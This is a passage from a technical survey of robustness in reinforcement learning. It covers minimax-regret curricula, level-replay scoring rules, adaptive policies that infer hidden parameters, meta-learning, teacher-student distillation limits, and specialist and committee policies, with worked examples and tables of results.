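Dennis and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a policy chosen by minimax regret succeeds in every level where success is possible. Suppose reaching the goal earns 9 to 10 points and failing earns 0 to 1. A policy that reaches every reachable goal has a gap of at most 1 in any level. A policy that fails in a solvable level has a gap of at least 8 there, so it can't have the smallest worst-case gap.

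The theorem requires that the returns for success vary by less than the difference between success and failure, and that the returns for failure do too. Suppose instead that success returns anything from 2 to 10 points, depending on speed. A careful policy might reach every goal but get 2 points where 10 are possible, a gap of 8. A reckless policy might get nearly the maximum return in most levels but fail in one where the best possible return is 2. Its largest gap is about 2, so minimax regret would select the reckless policy.

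The theorem also assumes that one policy can succeed in every solvable level. No policy can do this in Chen and colleagues' example, where the doors look identical and the agent gets only one guess.

Training may also never reach the equilibrium. If the antagonist can't solve a hard level either, PAIRED treats the level as impossible. Learning to build whole levels is also difficult, because the teacher makes many choices before it receives a single score. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness of such teachers partly to this problem and partly to a lack of variety in their levels. In their maze experiments, a teacher that built each level in advance did much worse than simpler methods that stored and replayed random levels.

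### Replaying and editing levels

Prioritized level replay (PLR), which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, has no learned teacher. It alternates between trying random new levels and replaying stored ones, and keeps the levels with the highest scores. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the probability of replaying level i as

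P_i = (1 − τ) × (1/rank_i)^(1/β) / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^(1/β) + τ × age_i / Σ_j age_j

The level with the highest score has rank 1. A level's age is the time since its last replay, β controls how strongly replay favors high-scoring levels, and τ is the proportion of replay based on age.

With three stored levels, β = 1 and τ = 0, the replay probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18%. If τ is 0.1 and the lowest-ranked level has gone 80 rounds without a replay, compared with 10 for each of the others, its probability rises to 24%. Replaying neglected levels matters because a score describes the policy at the time of the last attempt, and the policy may since have improved on the level or forgotten it.

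PLR depends on finding useful levels at random. ACCEL, from 2022, makes small changes to high-scoring stored levels to produce more like them. Sampling for Learnability (SFL) generates many random levels and trains on those that the student solves about half the time.

### Estimating the gap without an optimal policy

These methods need a score for each level but can't afford to train a specialist on it. The four most discussed scores are:

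| Score | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Positive value loss (PVL) | How far results exceed the critic's predictions, counting shortfalls as zero | Misses levels where the student does worse than expected |
| Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) | The highest return so far minus the critic's predictions | Is low until the student has had a good attempt |
| Learnability | p(1 − p), where p is the success rate | Needs many attempts and ignores everything except success |
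| Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA) | The best return that seemed possible during an attempt minus how the attempt turned out | Is too high if the critic is too optimistic |

PVL averages max(0, A_t) over the steps of an episode, where A_t is the estimated advantage at step t. MaxMC averages R_max − V(s_t), where R_max is the highest return so far in that level and V(s_t) is the critic's prediction. Mead and colleagues note that MaxMC suits only environments that give their reward at the final step.

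Learnability is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero for levels that the student always or never solves.

Mead and colleagues propose MNA. Suppose a level requires the student to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1 point. The critic predicts a return of 0.3 at the start and 0.8 once the student has the key, but the student then gets lost and receives a return of 0. PVL is zero because both predictions were higher than the outcome. MNA is high because it compares the outcome with the highest prediction, 0.8.

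In a deterministic environment with a perfect critic, the highest prediction is a return that some policy could achieve, so it gives a lower bound on the gap. A real critic can be wrong, so MNA looks only a limited number of steps ahead, averages over several such step limits, and gives a score of zero to any level the student has never solved.

Replacing the PVL or MaxMC score with MNA improved both PLR and ACCEL in ordinary mazes. In mazes with a key and a locked door, PLR did extremely poorly with PVL or MaxMC, but with MNA it was the best of the existing methods. Random levels rarely require the key, so the score has to identify the few that do.

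Mead and colleagues also trained a teacher that builds each part of the maze only when the student is about to see it, so the teacher can receive a score for each part instead of one for the whole level. With MNA, this teacher beat the replay methods in mazes with keys, especially when the mazes grew from 13 × 13 squares to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21. Training took about four times as long.

Results for learnability are less consistent. SFL, which can only use learnability to select from random levels, did poorly in Mead and colleagues' key mazes. Mitsides and colleagues chose learnability for their method after earlier research had found that PVL and MaxMC correlate poorly with it. Their method did well in a much more complex game, but it writes new levels, so its success doesn't show that learnability is the better score.

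In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) try to improve PVL instead. They argue that it captures only errors in the critic, so they add the error of a model trained to predict the next state. They also favor levels whose replay is followed by a fall in the estimated difficulty of other levels. After 10,000 updates, their students solved 22% more of the test mazes than ACCEL's, in relative terms, and training took 6% longer. The team stopped there partly because the performance of both methods fluctuated later in longer runs.

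### The cost of scoring

Scoring conditions takes simulation time that could go to training. To train on the worst 20%, for example, a simple method has to test five conditions for every one it uses.

In *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) predict the scores instead. They train a small model on the conditions already used and the policy's results in them. The model estimates the difficulty of many candidate conditions, and the policy trains on those with the highest combination of predicted difficulty and uncertainty. Including uncertainty leads the policy to train on unfamiliar conditions.

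Old results remain useful because a small update to the policy usually preserves the ranking of conditions by difficulty. The method therefore approximates training for CVaR without testing the rejected candidates. The predictions can be biased, though, and the model needs a description of each condition that relates to its difficulty, such as friction or mass rather than an arbitrary level number.

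### Impossible and noisy conditions

A condition where the policy can't improve may take up much of the training. In MT10, DRATS sets the achievable return for each task at 5,000 until the policy succeeds in more than half of its attempts at that task. If one task were impossible, its gap would stay near 1. Once the other nine tasks were nearly solved, the impossible task would get 77.5% of the episodes under that experiment's settings, and the others would get the minimum of 2.5% each.

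If the reference return is too low, DRATS can instead give too little data to a task that could still improve, as Corrado and colleagues acknowledge. The six robots have no clear point of success, so DRATS uses the highest return observed so far as the reference. If a robot could reach a return of 100 but has never exceeded 20, a policy that scores 20 appears to have no gap.

Learnability and MNA avoid impossible levels by giving a score of zero to levels the student has never solved. This also excludes levels that are possible but very hard, which the student can reach only if it first learns from easier levels.

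Mitsides and colleagues' method, DiCode, creates such intermediate levels with a language model. It picks a level that the student solves at least half the time, provided the student solves any existing variants of that level less than a quarter of the time. The language model receives the level's description and the student's success rates, then writes a new variant as code. In Craftax, a game of exploration and survival, DiCode's average return was 17% higher than that of the strongest alternative. Its students also won some late-game fights that students trained with the other methods never won.

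Randomness can make every score in the table misleading. If a coin flip decides whether the student gets 1 point or 0 on a level, regardless of what the student does, the true gap is zero and a perfect critic predicts 0.5. Yet PVL is 0.25, MaxMC is 0.5, learnability is at its maximum of 0.25, and MNA can also reach 0.25. With four attempts per policy, PAIRED's estimate averages 0.44 because it compares the antagonist's luckiest attempt with the student's average.

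None of these scores would fall with more training, so the level could keep getting training episodes. TRACED's prediction error has the same weakness, because no model can predict the coin. Measuring whether training on a level leads to any improvement would help, but slow progress on a hard level can look much like no progress.

Noise also affects methods that score whole tasks. Corrado and colleagues found that DRATS can misallocate training when batches are small. A small batch may contain no episodes from a task that the policy has already solved. The algorithm then records a return of zero for that task and sharply increases its share of training. Larger batches and smaller changes to the sampling probabilities reduce the problem.

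### Forgetting and unstable learning

Moving training to hard conditions can erase skills in easy ones. This happened with Corrado and colleagues' hard-first rule, even though every task kept a minimum share of the training. Nguyen and colleagues trained a language model only on hard problems, and it began to lose its ability to solve easy ones. Replaying old levels is one safeguard. DiCode also reserves 20% of its simulation budget for the full game, so that skills learned in special levels remain useful there.

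Long training can also damage the network's ability to learn. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained students with PLR for 2 billion steps on small, medium and large tasks in Kinetix, a large collection of generated physics tasks. The network's parameters grew the most in the large tasks, where the critic also became worse at ranking situations by their eventual return.

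Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) kept giving high scores to large tasks that the student rarely solved and that had low learnability. PLR uses the critic to calculate positive value loss (PVL), so if the critic gets worse, that can also distort which levels PLR chooses.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues then changed only how the student learns, leaving the rules for choosing levels as they were. They limited the size of each parameter and trained the critic to predict probabilities for ranges of returns instead of a single number. Together, these changes improved results with PLR, ACCEL and SFL. When the researchers extended training on small tasks to 5 billion steps, the ordinary student's return declined after 2 billion, while the modified student's kept rising.

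The changes also reduced forgetting. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained students on small tasks, then medium, then small again. When training returned to small tasks, the ordinary student lost much of what it had gained on medium ones, while the modified student kept more.

The same changes also improved ordinary domain randomization, where the distribution of levels never shifts, so these experiments don't prove that a shifting curriculum causes the damage. They do show that a flat learning curve can have causes other than the choice of levels. All the evidence comes from PPO on Kinetix, so other algorithms may behave differently.

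### The loss that resampling cannot remove

Resampling can reduce the performance lost to imperfect training, but it can't remove the loss that comes from making one policy compromise between environments. In MT10, the policy observes which task it faces. If its network is large enough to match a specialist policy on every task, the same policy is best for any sampling probabilities above zero. The probabilities then affect only whether and how quickly training finds that policy.

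However, if the robot can't see whether its floor is dry or icy, and 10% of floors are icy, training for the average produces a fast robot that does badly on ice. A sampler that favors conditions with larger gaps would then add more icy floors. Once there was enough ice to make medium speed the best choice, the gap would be larger on dry floors, and the sampler would favor those again.

At best, training would settle on the random mixture of fast and medium speed that minimax regret selects, and no sampling probabilities can make the largest gap any smaller. But switching to this mixture lowers the average return on the real mix of floors from 9.0 to about 7.9. A designer who cares only about that average should therefore not use the gaps to determine the final policy, although extra practice on ice could still help earlier in training.

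A sampler that follows the true gap would keep returning to such conditions even after the policy can't improve on them. Obando-Ceron and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this regret stagnation. Comparing the generalist with a specialist doesn't reveal the cause, because a specialist for ice would do well whether the generalist lacked practice or information. A better test is to train an oracle, which observes the context, on the same mix of conditions. If the oracle has no gap on ice, missing information is the more likely cause, and more episodes on ice won't solve the problem.

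## Policies that identify their environment and adapt

A robot that can't see which floor it is on may still be able to tell from how its wheels slip. Suppose it drives slowly for the first tenth of a crossing, identifies the floor, and then picks the best speed for the rest. If the return builds up evenly over the crossing, the robot earns 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 on a dry floor and 6 on ice. Its optimality gaps are 0.4 and 0, compared with 2 and 1 for a fixed medium speed. If the two floors are equally likely, it averages 7.8, close to the 8 of a robot that can see the floor.

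This result assumes that slow driving reveals the type of floor through slipping, because the return at that speed doesn't. It also assumes that the floor stays the same for the whole crossing.

### Estimating the hidden parameters

The most direct design estimates the hidden parameters and gives the estimates to the policy. *Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) trains two networks in simulation. The first, a "universal policy", receives the robot's state and the true values of parameters such as friction or mass. The second learns to predict those values from the current state and the three previous states and commands. At test time, its estimates replace the true values in the policy's input.

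At first, this combination did much worse than the universal policy with the true values. The estimator had trained only on movements that the policy made when given those values. A small error in the estimate led to a slightly wrong command, which produced a movement that was not in the training data, so the next estimate was worse. Yu and colleagues therefore ran the policy on the estimator's own predictions, labeled the resulting movements with the true values, and retrained the estimator on the old and new data. After three to five rounds, the combination did almost as well as the policy with the true values.

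A policy given the true parameters of its environment can still perform poorly in some conditions. A simulated one-legged hopper was trained on friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.0, but even when given the true coefficient, it hopped well only at about 0.6 and above.

### Memory without explicit estimates

With an explicit estimator, the designer must choose which parameters to estimate. Peng and colleagues avoided this choice by controlling their puck-pushing arm with a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers from one step to the next. Training adjusts what the network stores to increase the return. The critic received the true parameters during training, but the policy never did.

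On the real arm, a policy that received the last eight states and commands succeeded in 70% of 20 trials, compared with 67% for the policy without memory and 89% for the recurrent policy. In simulation, their success rates had been much closer, at 87%, 83% and 91% respectively. When the researchers attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid, the recurrent policy still succeeded 91% of the time.

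### Learning from a teacher with privileged information

In the third design, a policy with privileged information trains first and then serves as a teacher. Privileged information means facts that the simulator can supply but the real robot can't measure. Kumar and colleagues used this approach for the walking robot in a method called rapid motor adaptation (RMA):

1. An encoder compresses 17 numbers about the environment, including friction, payload and motor strength, into eight. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder together with a walking policy that receives those eight numbers.
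2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to predict the eight numbers from the last half second of states and commands. As with Yu and colleagues' estimator, it trains on walks that its own predictions produced.
3. On the real robot, the adaptation module updates its prediction 10 times a second, and the walking policy issues commands 100 times a second.

The encoding makes the prediction easier because the module doesn't need to distinguish between combinations of payload and motor strength that call for the same behavior.

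In simulation, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 62.4% for the Robust controller and 76.2% for the Expert, which receives the environment's true parameters. RMA therefore closed about 80% of the difference between the two. A version that estimated the 17 numbers directly succeeded in only 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues also gave the history straight to a single policy, but that policy walked unnaturally and performed poorly.

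Engineers still use this design. *HEFT* (2026) applies it to a full-size humanoid that carries heavy loads, then trains the policy further with the predicted encoding as its input. *Feeling Through the Load* (2026) applies it to a four-legged robot carrying a payload. It instead freezes the policy and retrains only the adaptation module, using the movements that the module's errors cause. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) combines an explicit estimate of the torso's mass distribution with learned encodings of the robot's dynamics and the terrain.

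Privileged information can also reduce the training shortfall. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (Hsieh, Hsieh et al., 2025) trained a simulated robot hand to turn a screwdriver. A policy with privileged information earned the most reward, and a student that learned from it and received a history of joint positions came close. A policy trained without privileged information did worst, and one trained with the information given only to the critic was in between. Longer training didn't help either of these last two policies catch up.

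### PrivilegedDreamer

The poor result for explicit estimation in Kumar and colleagues' test doesn't show that the approach fails in general, because 17 parameters are hard to separate using half a second of walking. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) estimated only one or two. It builds on DreamerV2, which learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on episodes that the model generates. It adds a recurrent network that estimates the hidden parameters and feeds the estimate into the model. The model then produces its own refined estimate, which goes to the policy and the critic.

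They compared it with four other methods on five simulated tasks. In the last two, the hidden parameter also changes what earns reward. For example, the sorting arm has to move heavy objects left and light ones right.

| Method | Walking | Pendulum | Throwing | Sorting | Point mass | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivilegedDreamer | 766 | 563 | 789 | 555 | 670 | 669 |
| DreamerV2 | 716 | 289 | 706 | 168 | 488 | 473 |
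| SAC | 475 | 455 | 946 | 75 | 393 | 469 |
| PPO | 80 | 470 | 707 | 230 | 546 | 407 |
| RMA | 75 | 517 | 625 | 82 | 545 | 369 |

PrivilegedDreamer's average is 41% higher than DreamerV2's. Its estimates of the environment's parameters came within 5% of the true values after a few steps. DreamerV2 also has a memory, so it could in principle have inferred the same parameters. But training that memory to predict them and passing the prediction to the policy left the average at 473, and the gain came only with PrivilegedDreamer's separate estimator.

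The comparison with RMA is weak evidence about that method. Kumar and colleagues trained their walking policy for 1.2 billion steps, whereas Byrd and colleagues trained every method for 2 million and suspect that RMA needed more. They also don't report results for a policy that receives the true parameters, so the remaining gap between such a policy and PrivilegedDreamer is unknown.

### Adapting on the spot or retraining for one condition

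An adaptive policy has to handle every condition in its training range. If a robot will work in one unusual condition for a long time, engineers can instead measure that condition and retrain the policy for it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, compared the two approaches on a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg. It had to walk with a 15 kg load, or on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. The table shows success rates in simulation:

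| Policy | Heavy load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization, excluding both conditions | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization, including both | 0% | 0% |
| RMA, trained on the wide ranges | 70% | 95% |
| Retrained with parameters fitted to data | 96% | 0% |
| Retrained in a learned model of the condition | 97% | 99% |

RMA and the second policy were trained on the same ranges, so the difference between them comes from adaptation. The size of that difference depends on the scoring, because the wide-randomization policy stayed stable by walking on its knees, which Dai and colleagues counted as failure.

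Fitting the parameters worked for the load but not for the floor, where it gave a friction coefficient of 0.89 instead of 0.25. The last method adjusts a neural network's predictions of the robot's movement, instead of named parameters, to match about 30 minutes of data from the new condition. It then trains the policy inside that network. With the heavy load, the resulting policy followed speed commands with an error of 0.24 m/s, compared with 0.44 for RMA. In five real-robot trials per condition, it succeeded four times with the load and five times on an oily surface, while the original policy always failed.

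RMA thus still had a sizable gap under the heavy load. But it needs only a fraction of a second of experience to adapt, and a robot that may step onto a new surface at any moment doesn't have time to collect 30 minutes of data.

### Meta-learning

Meta-learning means training a system so that it learns new tasks quickly. In its gradient-based form, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, training looks for policy parameters θ that are a good starting point for further learning:

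max_θ E over c of V_c(θ + η ∇V_c(θ))

The objective is the return after θ takes a gradient step of size η in condition c, not the return of θ itself. Suppose the best value of a single parameter is 6 in one condition and 10 in another, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. Starting from 8, the loss is 4 in both conditions. One step that covers half the distance to the best value reduces the loss to 1, and a second such step reduces it to 0.25. Irpan and Song point out that measuring the return after adaptation changes the objective, so one starting point can suit conditions whose best policies differ.

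Estimating the gradient takes several episodes in the new condition, and a robot may fall in each one. A less demanding alternative keeps the network fixed and searches for a good value of a short code that the policy receives as input, such as RMA's eight numbers. In Kumar and colleagues' test, this search used 40,000 steps, or nearly seven minutes of walking, and the policy then succeeded in only 41.7% of episodes. The simulator changed the robot's environment about once a second, which put any slow method at a disadvantage.

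A recurrent policy can also learn by updating its memory, without changing its parameters. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RL², a well-known algorithm of this type. Peng and colleagues' recurrent policy works similarly.

### Weighing information against reward

Yu and colleagues' estimator and RMA's adaptation module passively identify the environment from whatever movements the policy makes. The policy learned those movements with access to the environment's parameters, so training never rewarded it for testing the floor to discover them. A Bayes-adaptive policy also accounts for what each action would reveal about the environment.

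It keeps a belief b, which gives the probability of each possible context c, and updates it after every step with Bayes' rule:

b_new(c) ∝ b(c) × P_c(s' | s, a)

P_c(s' | s, a) is the probability in context c that action a leads from state s to state s'. Suppose 10% of floors are icy and the rest are dry, and a wheel slips in the first second with 60% probability on ice and 5% on a dry floor. A slip in that second raises the probability of ice from 10% to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.045), or 57%.

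If the state includes the belief, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, known as a Bayes-adaptive MDP. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the idea to Duff (2002). The optimal policy in this MDP explores exactly as much as the expected gain in return justifies.

The best test isn't always the most cautious one. Suppose the robot can recognize the floor after a tenth of the crossing at any speed, and 10% of floors are icy:

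| Speed for the first tenth | Return on a dry floor | Return on ice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 9.6 | 6.0 | 9.24 |
| Medium | 9.8 | 5.9 | 9.41 |
| Fast | 10.0 | 5.4 | 9.54 |

Starting fast is best on average, because most floors are dry and the robot can slow down if it slips. But if going fast on ice makes the robot fall and ends the crossing with a return of 0, the average for a fast start drops to 9.0, and a medium start is best. When fewer than about 3% of floors are icy, a medium start has a lower average return than a fast one, so a policy trained to maximize the average would start fast even though the robot would fall on ice.

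Exact beliefs are impractical for most robots. VariBAD, described as the landmark method of its kind in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trains one network to turn the history into an approximate belief and another to act on that belief. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) describes two problems with such approximations. One is posterior collapse, in which the learned belief hardly depends on the data. The other is the amortization gap, the error that comes from using a single network for every possible history instead of computing each belief separately.

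### Genetic circuits

*Sequential Design of Genetic Circuits Under Uncertainty With Reinforcement Learning* (Kobiela, Oyarzún and Gutmann, 2026) directly measures the remaining gap on a problem from biology. It trains policies that propose a series of five laboratory experiments. The reaction rates inside the cells differ between laboratories, and the policy has to infer their effects from the results so far.

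In one task, the policy chooses how strongly to activate a foreign gene in bacteria. Stronger activation produces more protein until it overloads the cell. The policy always proposes the same first experiment because it has no data yet. In simulations with 1,000 random sets of reaction rates, its last three proposals came close to the best possible yield.

The harder task is to design a ring of three genes, each suppressing the next, whose activity rises and falls at a chosen frequency. The policy controls three quantities, and four others are hidden from it. Its first design scored about as well as one from a policy trained to make a single proposal. That first design is still a compromise across the possible values of the hidden quantities, and later designs improve because the policy adapts.

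Kobiela and colleagues measured the optimality gap by comparing the adaptive policy with four specialists, which they call oracles, each trained for one known setting of the hidden quantities. The settings were the center of the range, a point on its boundary and two opposite corners. The adaptive policy performed nearly as well as the specialist in every setting except the corner where all four hidden quantities had their lowest values.

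Kobiela and colleagues think the amortization gap is the likely cause, because the policy trained on few settings similar to that corner. In four dimensions, a small region around a corner has only 1/16 of the volume of an equally wide region around the center. This can't be the whole explanation, since the policy did well at the opposite corner, which is equally isolated. Kobiela and colleagues suggest updating the policy during the experiments, which would require more computation between them. All the results come from simulated cells.

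### Too little time or too little evidence

Identifying the environment takes time, and some tasks allow too little. In Byrd and colleagues' throwing task, the policy has only a few steps to judge the ball's mass. PrivilegedDreamer, which estimates the mass, scored 789, while SAC, which doesn't, scored 946. Byrd and colleagues also blame errors in the model's long-range prediction of the ball's flight, so the short time may only partly explain PrivilegedDreamer's lower score.

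Different contexts can also look the same until the policy makes a mistake. Friction affects a foot's movement only when the foot starts to slide. If the robot's wheels don't slip on ice at slow speed, the robot can't detect the ice during the first tenth of the crossing and discovers it only after speeding up. If the first mistake is irreversible, as with Chen and colleagues' identical doors, memory doesn't help.

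### Changes during an episode

A policy that identifies its floor once and then stops checking can do worse than one that never adapts. Suppose the floor is dry for the first half of a crossing and icy for the second. The robot earns 0.6 points while it tests the floor, 4 more on the rest of the dry half, and nothing on the ice, for a total of 4.6. It would have earned 6 by moving at slow speed throughout, or 6.5 at medium speed. If it had kept checking and needed another tenth of the crossing to notice the ice, it would have earned 7.

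Continuous estimation can handle changes within an episode even when training never included them. Yu and colleagues trained a hopper with friction fixed during each episode, then tested it on a track with one stretch of different friction. The estimator detected the change, and the hopper did about as well as when the policy received the true friction. It did worse when the policy kept receiving the old value. RMA also did well in tests with frequent changes, but its training included them.

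### Conditions outside the training range

Adaptation sometimes works outside the training conditions. Kumar and colleagues' robot trained with payloads of up to 6 kg but carried up to 12 kg in the real world. With the adaptation module turned off, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it didn't move forward.

Yu and colleagues tested a policy on a cart that had to swing up and balance a pole longer and heavier than any in training. The policy did much better with the estimator's output than with the true values, which it had never received as inputs. The researchers suggest that the estimator was in effect switching between behaviors the policy had already learned.

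Estimating the environment can't make up for physics that the simulator leaves out. Hsieh and colleagues' simulator had no screw threads. On a real screwdriver, the policy trained in simulation completed 42% of the required turns on average and never finished the job. They used this policy to control the fingers while a person guided the arm, then trained a new policy on the recordings. With touch sensors and a short history of observations, the new policy completed 95% of the turns.

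### Students that can't copy their teacher

A teacher with privileged information may act in ways that its student can't reproduce. *RAIL* (2026) states that perfect imitation is possible only if the teacher's action depends solely on what the student can observe. If the teacher acts differently in two situations that look identical to the student, no amount of training will let the student match both actions.

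In the unseen-floor example, a teacher that observes the surface always goes fast on a dry floor and slowly on ice. If the two surfaces are equally likely, a student that has no memory and cannot observe the surface imitates the teacher most closely by going fast half the time and slowly the other half. Its average return is then 5.5, but it would get 6.5 by always going at medium speed, which the teacher never does.

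*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the general result for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of imitation error. The lowest achievable error equals the information that the teacher's action carries about the facts hidden from the student, which is one bit in the floor example. Here the teacher is a language model that can read a reference solution, and the student is the same model without it. When continuing partial answers that had led to failure, the smallest model reached the correct answer 77% of the time with the reference and 37% without. Training the student to imitate the teacher in such cases can make the student less certain without making it more accurate.

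The teacher also never demonstrates how to find the information the student lacks, because the teacher already has it. In one simulated task in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), the teacher is given the position of every box and moves to each one without turning. The student has a camera with a narrow field of view, so it has to keep turning to find the next box. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) describes the same problem in models that answer questions about images, where the teacher sees an enlarged crop of the important part and the student sees the whole image. Imitation teaches the student what to answer once it has the right view, but not when it needs a closer look or where to look.

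There are two main remedies. One is to reward the student directly for success, so that looking for information can increase its reward. *Look Before You LEAP* does this with rewards for verifiably correct answers. The other is to train a teacher that the student can copy. In a small grid world from the work on representational alignment, the teacher sees all eight neighboring squares and the student sees only the three in front of it. The teacher's fastest route involves no turning, but a student that copied it would run into obstacles it can't see. The teacher therefore has to turn to face each new direction before moving, which makes its route slower.

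## Specialists, modular networks and merging them into one policy

A robot that can see whether its floor is dry or icy has the information it needs to match both specialists, but its network may still fail to match them, possibly because its capacity is too limited. Suppose the best speeds on dry, wet and icy floors are 10, 9 and 2, and the robot receives the floor type as 0, 1 or 2. A network that can only compute a + b × floor can't produce all three speeds. Its closest fit, by squared error, is 11, 7 and 3. Adding a third parameter, c × floor², would let it produce all three exactly.

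The other reason is interference between conditions that share parameters. If the robot goes too fast on ice and an update lowers the shared parameter a, it also slows down on dry floors. Both losses are part of the training shortfall, because a better policy with the same information exists.

### Specialists that start from a generalist

Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning*, divided 256 levels of each of two Procgen games among 1, 4, 16 or 64 PPO agents, keeping the total number of training samples the same. In both games, agents trained on more levels learned faster at first but stopped improving at a lower return. The early part of a task is often the same in every variation. For example, a robot has to walk up to a chair before pushing it, whatever the chair's shape, so a generalist gets more practice at this than any specialist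 does.

A small maze shows how a generalist can get stuck. An agent moves along a corridor that splits into five branches, and it observes a number that identifies the branch containing the goal. The number is irrelevant in the corridor, so the network learns to ignore it. The agent then keeps going to the middle branch whatever the number is. Jia and colleagues call this "catastrophic ignorance".

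Their method combines the generalist's fast start with the specialists' higher returns:

1. Train a generalist on all conditions until its smoothed average return stops rising.
2. Find the conditions where it does worst and divide them into small groups. In most of the Procgen games, 75 specialists shared the 300 worst of 1,024 levels, four each.
3. Start each specialist as a copy of the generalist and train it only on its own group.
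4. Record successful episodes from the specialists, and from the generalist in the remaining conditions.
5. Resume training the generalist on all conditions, using both the ordinary reward and the recordings.

The last step can use the recordings in two ways. One adds a term to the objective that makes the recorded actions more probable. The other trains a second network to distinguish the generalist's behavior from the recordings, and rewards the generalist for behavior that the network can't distinguish from them.

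| Test | PPO alone | With specialists |
|---|---|---|
| BigFish, return on new levels | 24.3 | 30.0 |
| StarPilot, return on new levels | 38.0 | 48.7 |
| FruitBot, return on new levels | 29.1 | 30.5 |
| MT10, success rate | 58.4% | 77.5% |
| MT50, success rate | 31.1% | 43.5% |

The comparison counts the specialists' training samples, so the gains don't come from extra data. But Jia and colleagues chose the seven Procgen games that were hardest for PPO, which left the most room for improvement. On a chair-pushing task, the gain was small compared with the variation in the results.

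Simply imitating the recordings did not work. In BigFish, it gave a return of 22.1 on new levels, lower than PPO alone. The specialists trained separately, so they may act differently in similar situations, and an imitator has no reward to help it choose between their actions.

Specialists that started from scratch, or from a generalist that was still improving quickly, needed more samples in total. Once the generalist had stopped improving, waiting longer to start the specialists wasted samples and made little difference to how well they learned.

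### Policy committees

Engineers can also keep the specialists separate. *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (Ge, Lanier and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of policies so that most tasks have at least one good policy.

In one example from Ge and colleagues, a robot must run within 1 of a target speed, and the five tasks have targets of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100. Suppose there are only two policies. Ordinary clustering, which minimizes squared distances, would put 100 in its own group and group the other four speeds, which average 16. A policy that runs at 16 fails all four of those tasks. Policies that run at 11 and 21 would succeed at every task except the one at 100. Their method, PACMAN, looks for this kind of coverage.

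PACMAN first describes each task with a list of numerical parameters, such as target speed. Robot-arm tasks have no natural parameters, so a language model converts a short description of each one into 50 numbers. PACMAN then chooses K representative points so that as many tasks as possible are within ε of at least one point in every coordinate. For each point, it trains a separate policy on the tasks nearest to that point.

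The theory bounds the loss on covered tasks and guarantees that the committee covers a minimum share of tasks. If the reward per step changes by at most L for each unit of distance between tasks, the best policy for a representative loses at most about 2Lhε over h steps on any task it covers. With enough sample tasks, one of the algorithms for choosing representatives covers at least 63% of what the best K representatives could cover, minus a small sampling error. If three policies could cover 90% of tasks, the algorithm would cover at least about 57%, minus that error.

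The guarantee does not cover the other tasks. It also assumes that the tasks differ only in their rewards and that training finds a nearly optimal policy for each representative. The algorithm is practical only for tasks with few parameters, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The tasks in the robot-arm experiments differ in more than their rewards and have too many parameters for the algorithm to be practical, so the experiments test the idea without the guarantee.

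At deployment, PACMAN runs each policy for a few episodes on the new task and keeps the one with the highest average return. With three policies, it achieved a return of −54 on a running task, while the best competing method achieved −138. On robot-arm tasks not used in training, it succeeded 60% of the time after brief adaptation, compared with 44% for MOORE, the strongest single policy. PACMAN used MOORE to train each of its policies, so the improvement comes from having several. Part of it may come from extra capacity, since PACMAN has three networks.

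Ge and colleagues also report results without adaptation, but for these they score the committee by its best policy for each task. These results therefore show what the committee could achieve if the best policy were always chosen.

Performance eventually fell as the number of policies, K, increased, because each group then had too few training tasks for its policy to generalize.

### Choosing a policy and switching safely

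Choosing the wrong specialist can be worse than using a compromise. Suppose dry and icy floors are equally likely, and a selector picks the right specialist with probability a on either floor. The robot gets 10 or 6 on a dry floor and 6 or 0 on ice, depending on whether the choice is right, so its average return is

½[10a + 6(1 − a)] + ½[6a + 0(1 − a)] = 3 + 5a

A fixed medium speed averages 6.5, so the specialists are better only if the selector is right more than 70% of the time. Trying every policy first makes the choice more reliable, but most trials use the wrong policy, and each one could make a real robot fall.

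Switching policies during an episode creates another risk, even if every policy is safe by itself. Let x and y measure two errors in a robot's balance. Suppose policy A changes (x, y) to (2y, 0) in one step, and policy B changes it to (0, 2x). Either policy alone removes all the error within two steps. If the robot alternates between them, starting with A at (0, 1), the errors become (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0), doubling at every step. Requiring each policy to run for at least two steps would prevent this. Engineers can also train each policy to start from the states in which another might hand over control. The same problem arises when a robot switches to a policy for a particular fault.

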